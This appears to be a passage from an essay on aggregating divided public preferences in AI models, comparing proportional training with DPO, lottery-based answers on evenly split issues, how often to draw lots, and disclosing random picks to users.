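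Variety did help when the model had many attempts. On hard problems from the same set, at least one of 128 attempts was right 58 percent of the time with α at 1.1 times β, compared with 49 percent under standard training. This helps little when a user asks only once. The models were small and dated from 2023, so current models may lose less.

Kim and colleagues instead try to estimate each answer's share of first choices. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these shares exactly, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons. They do set an upper limit, however. If an answer's worst result against any rival is 45 percent, at most 45 percent of people can rank it first. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit:

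chance of answer i = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

where uᵢ is answer i's lowest support share against any rival. With two answers, this reproduces the support shares exactly. It also recovers the first choices in the health care cycle, 40, 35 and 25 percent. But in the example with a balanced answer, the limits are 45, 55 and 45 percent, so the balanced answer gets a 38 percent chance when only 10 percent of people rank it first. (Given how many people find that answer acceptable, this may be a welcome mistake.)

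Kim and colleagues compared the method with DPO on a three-billion-parameter model. The win rate is how often people, or simulated people, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Proportionality is the worst-served group's share of the output divided by its share of the population, so 100 percent would be perfect.

| Task | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, DPO |
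|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour, ten options | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Writing style | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

On expertise and style, the loss was at most a point, but proportionality improved only modestly. On colours the loss was large, and the worst-served group still got less than a tenth of its share. The expertise and style figures are noisy because GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited.

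A lower win rate is partly unavoidable, because siding with the majority raises win rate. On a 51-49 issue the loss is negligible. A model that always gives the majority answer, A, wins 50.5 percent of comparisons against a model that gives both answers equally often, while one that gives A 51 percent of the time wins 50.01 percent.

Proportional methods are also harder to manipulate. In a test with film rankings, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's chance of being chosen by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training and 1.2 under a maximal lottery. Under a slightly sharpened version of the proportional rule, the gain was less than 0.1 points. This could matter for a public consultation on a controversial issue, where organised groups have an incentive to exaggerate.

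A simpler solution for a two-sided issue needs no special training. Software outside the model can draw a random number, compare it with the published share of people who support one side, and instruct the model to argue for the side that comes up. The draw has exactly the intended odds and doesn't affect anything else the model does. Asking the model to toss an imaginary coin is less reliable, because the probability that it says "heads" depends on its training.

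### Why a draw might be fair

Tied elections are the most familiar precedent. In a 2017 race for Virginia's House of Delegates, a recount put the Democrat Shelly Simonds one vote ahead of the Republican David Yancey. The next day, a court accepted a disputed ballot for Yancey, which tied them at 11,608 votes each. On 4 January 2018, an election official broke the tie by drawing Yancey's name from a bowl. His win gave Republicans a 51-49 majority in the chamber.

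The lottery gave both candidates an equal chance, and everybody could watch. But the last ballot still raised Yancey's chance of winning from zero to 50 percent. A developer who tosses a coin only at exact ties would have the same problem.

The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries more generally in *Fairness* (1990). When several people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, such as a kidney, giving it to one of them leaves the others' claims unmet. A lottery at least gives each person a chance, which Broome regards as partly satisfying their claim. We might similarly say that each half of an evenly split public has an equal claim to hear its view from a model that everybody uses.

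But a model's attention, unlike a kidney, is easy to share between two sides. One answer can present both, and a million conversations can be split between them almost exactly in half. Broome's argument therefore supports a lottery only when something rules out sharing, such as a user's demand for a one-word answer.

Peter Stone defends lotteries on different grounds in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), arguing that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision when good reasons can't settle it. This fits commercial chatbots fairly well, because if nothing legitimate favours one side of a 50-50 issue, a random draw stops the developer from choosing the side that suits its business or pleases the current government. If a model's side depended on its panel, that side was already chosen by a kind of lottery, but one with unknown odds that nobody could inspect.

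The argument assumes that the good reasons really have run out, which an even split in public opinion doesn't establish.

Lotteries also appear in work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, 2021) discusses an imagined parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible a person finds it. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 49 percent of the votes has a 49 percent chance of winning. Delegates who hold a 51 percent majority therefore can't ignore the rest, and small groups have some bargaining power.

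Nick Bostrom, who proposed the parliament in 2009, had the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery, although the option with the most votes always wins. This rule avoids sometimes acting on a less plausible theory, but it would bring back the jump at 50 percent. The analogy with public opinion is also loose, because a theory gets seats according to how likely someone thinks it is to be true, not how many people hold it.

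### One draw per conversation, user or release

How often the developer draws lots matters at least as much as the odds. Suppose the odds are 51-49 in favour of private insurance. The net push is again relative to a model that always argues for the same side.

| When the draw takes place | What one user hears | What the public hears | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | Perhaps both sides on different days | A 51-49 mix | About 2% |
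| Once per user | The same side each time | A 51-49 mix | About 2% |
| Once per model release | The same side each time | One side | 100%, in a random direction |

A model that picks a side at random in each conversation hardly sways the public, but it is openly inconsistent, and a dissatisfied user can start new conversations until it picks the side they prefer.

Drawing once per user keeps the public balance and gives each person consistent answers. With a million users, the division would almost always be within 0.1 percentage points of 51-49. But the developer has to remember each user's draw, which is impossible for people who don't log in, and two friends who compare answers can still find a difference. Someone could also hear the same side for years because of a single draw.

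If the developer draws once per release, all users get the same answer, which makes the model easy to test and criticise. The draw is fair, but everyone then hears the same side until the next release, so for public influence this is hardly better than letting an accidental panel decide. Even with four releases a year, all four draws would favour the same side about one year in eight.

A developer could pick one person at random and train a model on that person's preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, a single model that mixes its answers can have exactly the same average effect on everybody's welfare. The choice of level still matters, because the average for the first method covers all the people the developer might have picked, and the public lives with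 only one of them, while the mixed model is certain to deliver the balance.

The developer must also decide whether to draw a side separately for each issue. Separate draws could make the model argue for a government health system in one sentence and for abolishing the taxes that fund it in the next. Drawing a real survey respondent and using that person's answers for the whole conversation would keep related views together. If the developer used one respondent's answers for an entire release, though, the model would lean the same way on many issues.

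### What a drawn answer tells the user

Someone who says "I support private insurance because it gives people more choice" implies that the reason led to the conclusion. A model assigned its side by a coin toss would be inventing the reason afterwards, and a user who wanted its judgement would get a random choice that looked like one.

The model can avoid this by saying what happened: "You asked me to pick, so I chose at random and got private insurance. Here is the best case for it." This is honest, and the arguments can still be useful. It also largely resolves the complaint about contradictory answers, since nobody expects two random picks to match. But it gives users no reason to adopt the side that came up, and some will think they could have tossed a coin themselves.

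A random draw is hard to defend if users aren't told about it. A user can't tell from one conversation that someone else got the opposite answer, and people who act on the answer may think the model weighed the evidence. Mishra (2023) proposes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes how they built and tested a model. Auditors could then check the odds by asking the same question a few thousand times. Most users never read a model card, so the answer should also mention the draw.

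Proportional draws raise a further problem on lopsided issues. If 5 percent of people opposed equal rights for women, a proportional model would argue against those rights in 50,000 of every million conversations on the subject. It would also defend factual errors as often as people believed them. A developer can prevent this by drawing lots only on value questions where support lies between, say, 45 and 55 percent, and by excluding views that violate its basic commitments. But it must then judge what counts as contested, as it must with abstention, and the model's behaviour will again change abruptly at the edges of that range.

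Even within the band, a lottery is better suited to handing out a good than to stating a belief. Virginia had to give the seat to someone, but a model doesn't have to hold an opinion about health insurance. A person with no more reason to believe one thing than another can suspend judgement, and it would be odd to toss a coin instead. An undecided voter in the polling booth, however, has to mark one box or leave the question blank. If that voter asks the model to pick, an openly random choice at least avoids pushing every such voter towards the same box.
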